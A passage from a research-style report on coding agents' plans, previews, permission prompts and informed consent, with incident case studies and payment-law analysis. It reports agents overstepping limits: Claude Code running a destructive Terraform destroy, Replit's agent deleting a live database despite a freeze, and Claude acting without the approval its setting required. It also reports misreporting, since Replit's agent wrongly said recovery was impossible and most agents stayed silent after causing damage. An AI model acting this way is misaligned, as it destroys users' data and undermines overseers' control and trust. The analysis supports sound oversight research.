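| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |

Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan is probably too vague to guide an agent if it lacks steps, file locations or tests. More than half of these plans fall short by that standard, though some tests may appear under headings that the researchers didn't classify. A list of files also helps reviewers, who can compare it with the files the agent changed.

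Only about a quarter of the plans have a section on constraints, where a developer would naturally write what the agent must leave alone. Developers on Reddit recommend stating such limits explicitly. One writes down the files the agent may change, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch.

Of the 85 plans, 78 appear in only one *commit* (a saved set of changes), and people revised the other seven later. Developers may have changed the agent's version of some of those 78 before the first commit, but the project's history doesn't record such edits. The history also doesn't reliably show who wrote a plan. The commits for 27 plans name an AI tool as a co-author, but an agent may have drafted many of the others too. The search could only find plans that someone had kept and shared, so plans that went badly may be missing because their owners deleted them.

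### Whether an approved plan reduces later checking

Developers say a good plan lets them stop watching the agent. Participants in Park and colleagues' study drew waiting and monitoring as separate stages. While the agent worked, one participant planned the next task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. Reddit users said detailed plans let agents run for days without interruption, or finish in one pass without corrections.

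Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also rarely watched their agents, but the tasks they delegated in serious projects typically took an agent a minute or less, so they lost little time by waiting for the result. Someone whose agent goes wrong early in a run of several days would lose much more.

The accounts differ on whether people still need to check the finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude, citing five of their 17 participants, that participants relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed the work and treated it as a faithful picture of what the agent had done. One of the five said he just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. But he also said that only what the agent had done in the end mattered, so he may have skipped its reasoning but still checked its result. The researchers also think the effort developers put into plans suggests that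 they expect agents to follow them, but developers might plan carefully just because it gets them better code.

Another participant read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Participants were less strict with prototypes, so part of the disagreement may come from the kind of work people had in mind.

One participant in Park and colleagues' study said a plan can't replace reviewing the finished work, because it can't contain everything he wants and the agent guesses to fill the gaps. He looks for those guesses when he reviews. A Reddit user checks whether the agent has added anything outside the plan, and objects even if the addition looks reasonable. A plan gives developers like these something to compare the result with, but it may not shorten their review.

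Review remains a large part of what developers discuss. Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring in the first 30 Reddit threads they analysed. These counts don't measure how much time developers spend on each activity, and the researchers had chosen threads with an unusual amount of material on supervision.

Developers who treat the plan as a record of the work risk being misled. In Liu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, coding agents often skipped planned phases or added new ones. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent.

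As in the Excel study, any drop in checking after planning could mean either that the work is better or that people look at it less closely. Park and colleagues propose testing whether more effort in planning reduces later correction, which neither they nor Dhanorkar and colleagues measured. Counting corrections wouldn't be enough, because reviewers don't correct errors they overlook. Researchers would need to plant some departures from the plan and see whether people who had approved it found more or fewer of them than people who had never seen it.

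### What people skip

*Let the Agent Do It?* has the most detailed figures on what developers leave unread, though it asked about permission prompts and supervision in general and not about plans. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
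| Pays close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Sometimes skips or cuts short the review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

Far more people say they pay close attention than say they read requests carefully. The wording of the question evidently affects the answer, and the true rate of careful reading could be lower than either figure. Respondents also rated themselves generously elsewhere in the survey. Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agent was doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

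How closely developers supervise agents depends on the situation. In the survey, 70.1% said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they ease off once an agent has performed well several times. Time pressure can override both considerations. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they decided to test whether the code worked and ship it without reading any of it. Another had worried about permission requests at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar ones. The researchers drew on accounts like these for their warning, mentioned earlier, that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

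It makes sense to save attention for risky actions if they look risky. A request to delete files looks risky, and 69.2% of respondents are less willing to grant one. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the request to send `report.csv` to an approved auditor looks routine, so someone who reads closely only when a request seems dangerous or unexpected would probably skim it.

### People who don't program

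Professional developers who doubt a plan can check the code or the tests, but they lose that advantage when they work with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants said she usually had to trust the model about software libraries she had never used. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". The bookkeeper would be in much the same position reading the `find` command.

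The available research on non-programmers is mostly about code, not plans. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI, a practice known as *vibe coding*. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including its weaknesses. But the only people who reported never checking the code before using it were in the group without a programming background, while about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it. Less experienced people also relied more on asking the AI to try again than on finding the fault themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an extreme case from a study of livestreamed sessions, in which one person pasted 31 error messages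 in a row into the AI as prompts.

These answers suggest that people can know about the risk and still not check, or not be able to. A plan in ordinary language might help non-programmers, because it may be the only part of the work they can read. They would also depend more on the plan being accurate, since they couldn't easily compare it with the code.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a more successful approach, though it concerns only one person. She had completed an online AI course and built more than 20 small projects with Google's AI tools. She wrote a specification in Romanian for an app to manage school trips, then had Google AI Studio build it. The AI made significant mistakes, but she tested the app, had the faults corrected and ended up with the program she needed. She could judge the result by using it, without understanding the code. The bookkeeper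 could check the agent's work this way only if it first deleted her invoices from a copy.

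## Incidents in which a preview was missing, unreadable or unread

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses at DataTalks.Club, let an agent delete the platform they ran on, even though he can read a Terraform plan. His detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes two Terraform operations about an hour apart that evening. After stopping the first because a list looked wrong, he let the second run because a sentence sounded right to him.

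### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where the course platform already ran. He managed the platform with Terraform, which works out its changes from a configuration and a saved record of what exists. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two sites apart, but he added the new one to the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

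At about 10 pm, Grigorev had Claude run Terraform's plan command and then its apply command, without reviewing the plan himself. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the course platform and began to build everything again, as in KodeKloud's example of the five servers. Grigorev saw a long list of resources being created and knew they already existed. He asked Claude why this was happening and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

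He told Claude to use the AWS command-line tool to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one.

Claude then wrote that it couldn't finish the job that way and would run `terraform destroy`. It said that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop Claude. But the state file now listed the real course platform, and the command deleted its database, private network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic backups disappeared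 with it.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* gives a matching summary, but it draws on Grigorev's post and a news article about the case, so it adds little independent confirmation.

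### One list that helped and one that nobody saw

The first list helped because Grigorev knew the platform already existed, so he could tell that such a long list of new resources was wrong without understanding each entry. If he had read it before Claude ran the apply command, there would have been no duplicates to clean up, and Claude would have had no reason to run `terraform destroy`.

Before the second operation, he saw only a plan in words. The sentence about cleaning up through Terraform would have been accurate with the state file that Terraform had created that evening, but the same sentence became dangerous when the old file replaced that one. The bookkeeper's "older than a year" was misleading in a similar way.

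`terraform destroy` normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. He could also have done a dry run of the deletion with `terraform plan -destroy`.

It isn't certain that he would have caught the mistake in that list. The duplicates and the originals came from the same configuration, so Terraform would have used the same names for both. These two simplified entries, with invented identifiers, show how alike they could look. The first would delete a duplicate network and the second the real one:

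```
# aws_vpc.main will be destroyed
  - id = "vpc-0a11" -> null

# aws_vpc.main will be destroyed
  - id = "vpc-0f92" -> null
```

The length of the list would have been a better clue. Grigorev had cancelled the first operation partway through, so a list of deletions covering the whole platform should have been longer than he expected. He had noticed a similar mismatch an hour earlier.

Binding might have protected him even if he had misread the list, but only if Claude had saved the deletion plan before it unpacked the archive and the old state file replaced the current one. Terraform would then have rejected the plan because the old file belonged to a different series of records. A plan saved after the replacement would have passed this check and deleted the platform as shown.

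### Grigorev's new rules

Grigorev blames himself for treating the plan, apply and destroy commands as work he could delegate. He adopted three rules for Terraform:

- Agents no longer execute commands.
- He reviews every plan manually.
- He runs every destructive action himself.

He also withdrew Claude's permission to write files in this work, which would have prevented the swap of the state files.

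The rules restore the missing step, but they work only as long as he keeps reading the plans. Several of his other changes don't depend on that. He moved the state file to shared online storage, so Terraform can still access it when he changes computers. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, so someone must remove it before a destroy command can succeed. He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

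If deletion protection had been on in February, the same unread command would probably have failed when it reached the database. A preview would still have been useful for the network and the servers, but a mistake there would have meant hours of rebuilding rather than the loss of his students' work.

### 290 reports of misused files

We can't tell from a single case how often people approve commands without useful information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. "YOLO mode" is a common nickname for letting an agent run everything without asking.

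The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

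The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, and the researchers reviewed its output. A report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105.

The 105 reports divide into two overlapping groups:

| Problem with the user's review | Reports |
|---|---|
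| The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 |
| The prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide | 31 |

These add up to 111, so at least six reports had both problems. Users in the larger group saw no prompts because they had turned them off. According to Zhong and colleagues, they did this to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The totals include some of the 83 weaknesses, so they don't mean that 105 people lost files.

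In the second group, some prompts were too long to follow and others too short to reveal anything. One report concerns this command:

```
python3 setup.py
```

A command that runs `setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but a user who approves it authorizes every instruction in that file, which could delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. The prompt shows exactly what the harness will run, so it is faithful and could easily be binding, yet the user learns almost nothing from it about what the command will do. To find out, she would have to read the file, and the file may start other programs.

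In the researchers' example of a long prompt, they asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex responded with a prompt showing a small program that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for both words, whereas a diff would have needed two lines. Codex also offered not to ask again about commands starting with `sed -i`, which would have let it use `sed` to edit any file it could reach.

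Rules based on a command's wording fail for the same reason. A user who wants to prevent deletions has to block `rm`, `unlink`, the bookkeeper's `find` with `-delete`, and the deletion functions of every programming language on the computer. Filters that matched the command's wording instead of checking its effect contributed to the incidents in 52 reports.

Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them afterwards that something went wrong. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where a report recorded its reaction. Among the cases where a report recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to put right.

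### Showing the effect instead of the command

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a *filesystem* (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that sits between the agent and the user's real files. A command has to go through the filesystem to change a file, even when the user can't tell what the command is for.

YoloFS combines three mechanisms:

1. *Staging.* When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real. At the end, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.
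2. *Snapshots.* After each command, YoloFS saves the state of the files and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
3. *Permission by file.* Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS stops the agent before it opens a protected file and asks the user. Her answer can apply to that file from then on, whatever command tries to open it.

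For the bookkeeper, this would mean staging the whole session. The agent could run its `find` command without asking, and she would then see a list of 41 deleted files while the originals were still in place. Committing would apply the staged result without running the command again, so it would delete only files on that list. She would still have to recognise that the Harbour Cafe file wasn't a draft.

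YoloFS would have done less for Grigorev. It could have shown him that unpacking the archive replaced the state file, which he missed. But it stages only files on the user's computer, and `terraform destroy` sent its requests to AWS. The researchers treat databases and cloud services as a separate problem, though they think the same approach could apply there.

### How the researchers tested it

The first test had 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted the documentation. In some tasks the agent could have discovered the damage by reading a short script, while in others the damage came from a compiled program that it couldn't easily read. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

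| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Noticed and reversed the damage in 8, left it staged for the user in 3 |

Codex asked for approval because its sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach, had blocked the command. The prompts showed the command but not the damage it could do, so the researchers didn't count them as successes.

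With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command but got no extra instruction to look for damage. In eight tasks, the list was enough for it to notice the damage. This is good evidence that a report of effects can help a reader who couldn't judge the command, although the reader was a model.

In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. In another, an installation overwrote the project's settings, and in the third, a program for repairing settings reset them. Claude did not recognize damage that seemed to fit the task, and whether it could have read the script beforehand made no obvious difference.

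The user would have to catch those three, but no users took part in the test. Zhong and colleagues correctly call the damage "user-correctable" because it was still staged and visible. However, participants in He and colleagues' experiment accepted flawed plans that sounded sensible, and a user might also accept the deletion of a source folder after a deployment, as Claude did.

The final list of changes can also become too long to read. In a speed test, the researchers used YoloFS for realistic work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. A user might reasonably check only deletions, or only changes outside the project folder, but this works only if she knows where to look.

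A second test measured interruptions in 112 routine tasks, such as copying or renaming one file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4. A program approved every prompt, so the test measured how often users would be interrupted but not how well they would decide.

The count also leaves out the review at the end. If the user reviewed the changes after each of these small tasks, she would act about 1.4 times per task, more often than without YoloFS. She would act less often only if she reviewed many tasks together, which makes the list she has to review longer.

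### Replit's database and its planning mode

YoloFS couldn't have protected the database in a widely reported case from July 2025 either. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

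In an explanation quoted by 80 Level, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. It said it had thought this was safe because a tool called Drizzle had shown a kind of preview, the message "No changes detected". Drizzle compares the structure of a database, such as its tables and columns, with the structure the software is written to use. The message would therefore be little evidence that the rows inside the tables were safe. Nobody seems to have verified this explanation, and the agent had already been wrong about the recovery.

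In a post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduced in part, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a review of the incident. According to Fortune, he also wrote that Replit was working on a "planning/chat-only mode so you can strategize without risking your codebase". Replit announced Plan mode less than seven weeks later in *September 5, 2025* (2025), an entry in its list of product changes.

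According to Replit, the agent can discuss the project and write a list of tasks in this mode without modifying code or data. The user can then revise the plan, cancel it, or have the agent build it in the current session or in the background. Changes made in the background wait for the user's review unless she chooses to have them applied automatically. On another page of its documentation, Replit describes planning "without a separate mode" and tells users to say so explicitly if they want only a plan. Such a request would have some of the same weakness as the freeze, unless the software also blocks changes while the agent plans.

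Plan mode would have enforced Lemkin's freeze while he stayed in it, but it wouldn't have made the agent safer once he let it build again. A list of development tasks is very unlikely to have included a step to delete the live database.

Another of Masad's measures addresses the deletion more directly. He said Replit had begun to separate the development database from the live one "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. According to Replit, the agent can now change only the development database, so it can't delete live records even if a user gives careless approval in the chat.

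When a user publishes an app, Replit handles changes to the structure of the live database in a separate step. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of the live system with the changes made, and applies them only after she approves. She still has to understand the questions, though. If she renames a column from `phone` to `telephone`, for example, she has to confirm that it is a rename. Otherwise, the software drops the old column and every phone number in it.

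### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely include cases where a preview worked. If the long list had led Grigorev to cancel the first operation, find his state file and stop there, it would have prevented an expensive mistake, and he would have had little reason to write about it. There would also have been nothing to record in the AI Incident Database or a collection like the one by Zhong and colleagues.

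Comparing counts of incident reports can make a useful preview look useless. Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands trigger a prompt and users refuse 900 of them, while another 100 run without a prompt. If every dangerous command that runs leads to a report, 100 reports will involve an approved prompt and 100 will involve no prompt. The counts are equal, even though users refused 90% of the dangerous commands they were prompted about.

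For the same reason, the 80 reports with automatic approval don't show how risky it is to turn prompts off. Nobody knows how many dangerous commands users faced with or without automatic approval. The 80 reports are 28% of the 290, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the reports cover 13 products over two years.

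The reports may also understate the user's part. Most are product complaints, and people who file them have little reason to mention that they clicked "approve" without reading. Harm that users don't notice appears only if a researcher finds it. In 8% of the reports with information on whether the affected user noticed the harm, the user never did, and those cases came from security researchers.

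Still, the reports are good evidence of how previews fail. A single case can show that an expert may accept a sentence in place of a list, or that a two-word command can hide an entire program. To learn how often previews succeed, researchers would need records of what users refused and why, which the companies that make the agents could keep.

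## Informing consent and recording it

Records of what users approve and refuse would show which button each person clicked, but not what they thought they were agreeing to. Hospitals have had this problem with consent forms for decades, because patients can sign forms they haven't understood. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* attributes considerable misunderstanding to this double meaning.

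Consent can mean *autonomous authorization*, in which a person substantially understands a proposal, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorizes someone to carry it out. It can also mean *effective consent*, which is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a requirement for a signature, a witness or a day's wait.

Informed consent and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, 19-year-old Carol decides, after long discussions with doctors and friends, to give a kidney to her injured twin. She understands the operation and authorizes it, but her consent isn't legally valid because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even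 if the patient hadn't.

To authorize a plan, a person must also knowingly take on some responsibility for the act and give someone else the right to perform it. A patient who simply submits to a doctor's orders hasn't used her own authority to permit anything. If the bookkeeper clicks "approve" only because the agent won't continue until she does, she has probably gone along with the plan without authorizing it.

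Faden and Beauchamp limit their account to medicine and research, so it applies to software only by analogy. A patient usually responds to a doctor's proposal, whereas the bookkeeper set the task herself and authorized something before any preview appeared. It is unclear how much she authorized. She could authorize the agent broadly, to tidy the folder within certain limits, or narrowly, to delete 41 named files.

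### The conditions applied to one approval

Suppose the bookkeeper approved the dry-run list of 41 files, and a month later the firm can't find its record of the Harbour Cafe debt. The literature on informed consent usually names four conditions for a valid consent, besides the act of consenting itself. This is what each would require here, and what evidence would show that she met it:

| Condition | What it requires here | Evidence |
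|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The display gave her the facts that mattered to the decision | A copy of the screen as she saw it, compared with the actual effects |
| Understanding | She knew which files would go and whether she could get them back | Her answers to questions before the deletion |
| Voluntariness | She could refuse without undue pressure | A refusal option that worked, the agent's messages and any deadline |
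| Competence | She was able to judge this kind of deletion | Her results on similar lists with known errors |

The list would satisfy a rule that the agent must name every file, but it left out that the deletion was permanent, that one invoice was unpaid and that the accountant's copies would disappear too. Disclosure isn't always necessary, either. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a doctor who needs an operation may already know enough to consent. A system administrator might understand the `find` command without explanation.

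Understanding is harder to establish from a log. If the bookkeeper approved 41 lines after two seconds, she almost certainly didn't read them, but a longer delay wouldn't prove that she understood them. In a minute, she may have read every line and still not known that the Harbour file was a sent invoice. Even with the best screen in the ledger experiment, people got 18% of the comprehension questions wrong.

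To judge whether she approved the deletion voluntarily, the firm would need to know what happened before she clicked. Her manager may have told her to clear the folder by six o'clock, or the agent may have kept proposing the same deletion after she refused. Neither would necessarily make her approval involuntary, but the log entry for the final click wouldn't record either one.

Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, and note that it can change over time and comes in degrees. The bookkeeper is competent to judge whether the firm needs an invoice, but not whether a shell command selects the right files. An administrator may be able to judge the command but know nothing about the Harbour debt. The firm could ask the administrator to check the command and the bookkeeper to check the list, so each approves the part they can judge.

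### What current agents treat as permission

A log is even less informative if the software can act without an approval the user thought it needed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found such a case. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval", but with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. The technical record of the request contained the entry `approvalRequired: false`.

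When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Claude clearly didn't ask for approval. An email draft does little harm, since the user can delete it. Still, someone who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked, and she couldn't turn off these automatic decisions without blocking the tool altogether.

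In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings. The agent opened Gmail without approval, although chat mode required permission for the same access. Codex had an automatic reviewer too, but users had to switch it on and could switch it off at any time.

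Users also need a way to withdraw consent. Once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but it still applied if the user returned to an old session, so a user could wrongly believe that it had ended.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Five predicted the user's rules from context, such as her request, instead of asking her to set them. Even a good prediction of what she would allow isn't her authorization unless she knowingly left that choice to the software.

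The five commercial agents are closed products that change often, so some of these details may already be out of date. The details still show that a setting's name may not accurately describe what the user has agreed to.

### Signed approvals for purchases

Payment companies are trying to turn approvals into reliable evidence. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common way for agents, shops and payment companies to exchange approvals. AP2 uses digitally signed documents called *mandates*. Only the holder of a secret key can produce each signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the document.

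Suppose someone asks an agent to buy trainers for $199. If she is present for the payment, the purchase works as follows under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the purchase.
2. The agent prepares a *checkout mandate*, which covers what she is buying, and a *payment mandate*, which covers the payee, the amount and the means of payment.
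3. A *trusted surface* shows her the contents of both mandates. This is a screen run by ordinary code, because the protocol forbids a language model in this role.
4. She confirms, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The payment companies check the payment mandate, and the shop checks the checkout mandate against the basket.
6. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

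Both mandates include a *hash*, a short code computed from the text of the shop's description. If the shop raises the price to $219 after she approves, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails. The approval is therefore binding, as a saved Terraform plan is, but it also binds the shop.

The user can also leave before the agent finds anything to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an *open mandate* with limits on the items, shops or amount. When the agent finds a match, it signs a *closed mandate* for that purchase, and the shop and the payment companies check it against the user's limits. If the shop isn't sure it can meet the user's requirements, it can ask the user to come back and confirm.

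Before the user leaves, the agent "must repeat back" what it thinks she wants it to buy, and she has to approve this. This step gives her a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood her, but it doesn't test whether she has understood the agent.

A language model fills in the mandates before anyone signs them. Suppose the user wants toner for her printer, and the agent chooses a cartridge for a similar printer. The trusted surface accurately displays the name of the wrong cartridge, and she approves it. The signatures are valid, the hashes match, and the shop sends exactly what the mandate describes. AP2 would have protected her if the shop had sent a different cartridge or charged more, but it doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants.

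### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the user later disputes the purchase, the parties can gather the mandates and receipts, check the signatures and recompute the hashes. According to the AP2 specification, they can then use the documents as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw". The documents can show which contents the trusted surface signed, but the user saw those contents only if the surface displayed them properly and she looked.

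The strength of this evidence depends on whose key is used to sign. In one version of the protocol, the trusted surface signs with the user's own key, and in another it signs with a key that belongs to the company providing the agent. One company may also take on several or all of the roles. If it supplies the agent, runs the approval screen and signs for the user, the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval. A shop might accept that, but it would be weak evidence against the user in a dispute with the company.

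AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss. The specification leaves open the dispute process and the rules for storing and retrieving mandates. According to the AP2 documentation, the protocol is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks work out their own liability rules.

The protocol is also still a draft. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent. A working group led by members from Mastercard and Visa is to develop specifications from them. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the contributions as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop further. Version 0.2 of AP2, which introduced purchases without the user present, is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent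 Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorized an agent to do.

### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

European banks already have to bind some approvals to a displayed transaction. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 applies to remote electronic payments that require strong authentication, such as a password together with a code from the customer's phone. The bank or other payment provider must do four things:

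1. Make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. Generate an authentication code that is specific to both.
3. Accept the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
4. Invalidate the code if either one changes.

The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*. If the bookkeeper approves €8,000 to a paper supplier and a malicious program then changes the payee, the code no longer works. But if the agent took the payment details from a forged invoice, the bank would display the forger as the payee, and a code based on her approval would be valid.

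Dynamic linking covers less than an AP2 mandate, because it includes the amount and the payee but not the goods. Two cartridges at the same price from the same shop would look identical to the bank. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the named payees. If the agent swapped the amounts for two suppliers in the batch, the total and the list of payees would stay the same. Some payments are also exempt, including some small ones.

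EU law doesn't treat the resulting record as conclusive. Under Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the provider's record that someone used her card or account isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized it.

### Errors made with someone else's program

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. Section 10 lets people avoid the effects of an error they make while dealing with another party's *electronic agent*, which can be as simple as a shop's ordering program. This applies only if the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have used or benefited from it.

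For example, a customer ordering cartridges types 100 instead of 10, and the shop's program accepts the order immediately. She can probably cancel it under section 10. The official comment on the section recommends confirmation screens as a safeguard, and they make such errors less likely. But if the program first shows her a confirmation screen with the number 100 and a way to change it, and she overlooks the error anyway, she loses this protection.

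Section 10 doesn't directly cover mistakes by her own agent. If she asks it for 10 cartridges and it orders 100, the error isn't hers, and she wasn't dealing with another party's program. If she overlooked the number in the agent's preview, the error would be hers, but she would have made it while dealing with her own agent. Section 14 of the same act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Whether she can cancel would depend on other law, such as the rules on mistake, and on her contract with the shop. Section 10 could still apply if the shop provided the agent she was dealing with.

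Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a discussion of this gap at a FIDO conference. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said that people's legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A large body of law also covers delegation, but it developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson welcomed the work on technical protocols but thought regulation would be necessary in the long term.

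### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias).

The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. An agent that deletes invoice drafts, writes ordinary software or buys toner normally wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that the bookkeeper's firm used to rank job applicants probably would.

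These duties haven't started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A manager may know that people tend to trust rankings too much and still accept a bad one because nothing about it looks wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could test whether managers catch errors by planting some in the rankings and reporting the unsafe approval rate. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

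### Whom a record protects

A record protects the user when the agent or the shop does something she didn't approve. If she has a signed mandate for $199 and the shop charges $299, she doesn't have to rely on her memory or the company's account. A saved preview can also show that the software gave her too little information. If the preview showed only `python3 setup.py`, the company would have trouble arguing that she knowingly approved deleting a folder.

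The same record works against her if the agent does exactly what the preview showed but she misunderstood the preview. The bookkeeper's approval of the 41 files would then prove that she had agreed to delete the Harbour invoice. Better binding could make such disputes a larger share of the total. If the software rejects every purchase that differs from the mandate, few of those purchases will lead to a dispute, and more of the remaining disputes will concern purchases that match the mandate but not what the user wanted.

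According to Faden and Beauchamp, someone who authorizes an act usually takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, provided that the other party carries it out properly. This is a reason to hold the bookkeeper responsible if she understood the deletion, but not if she only clicked a button to satisfy the software's rule. Since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, a company can't reasonably assume that a click shows understanding.

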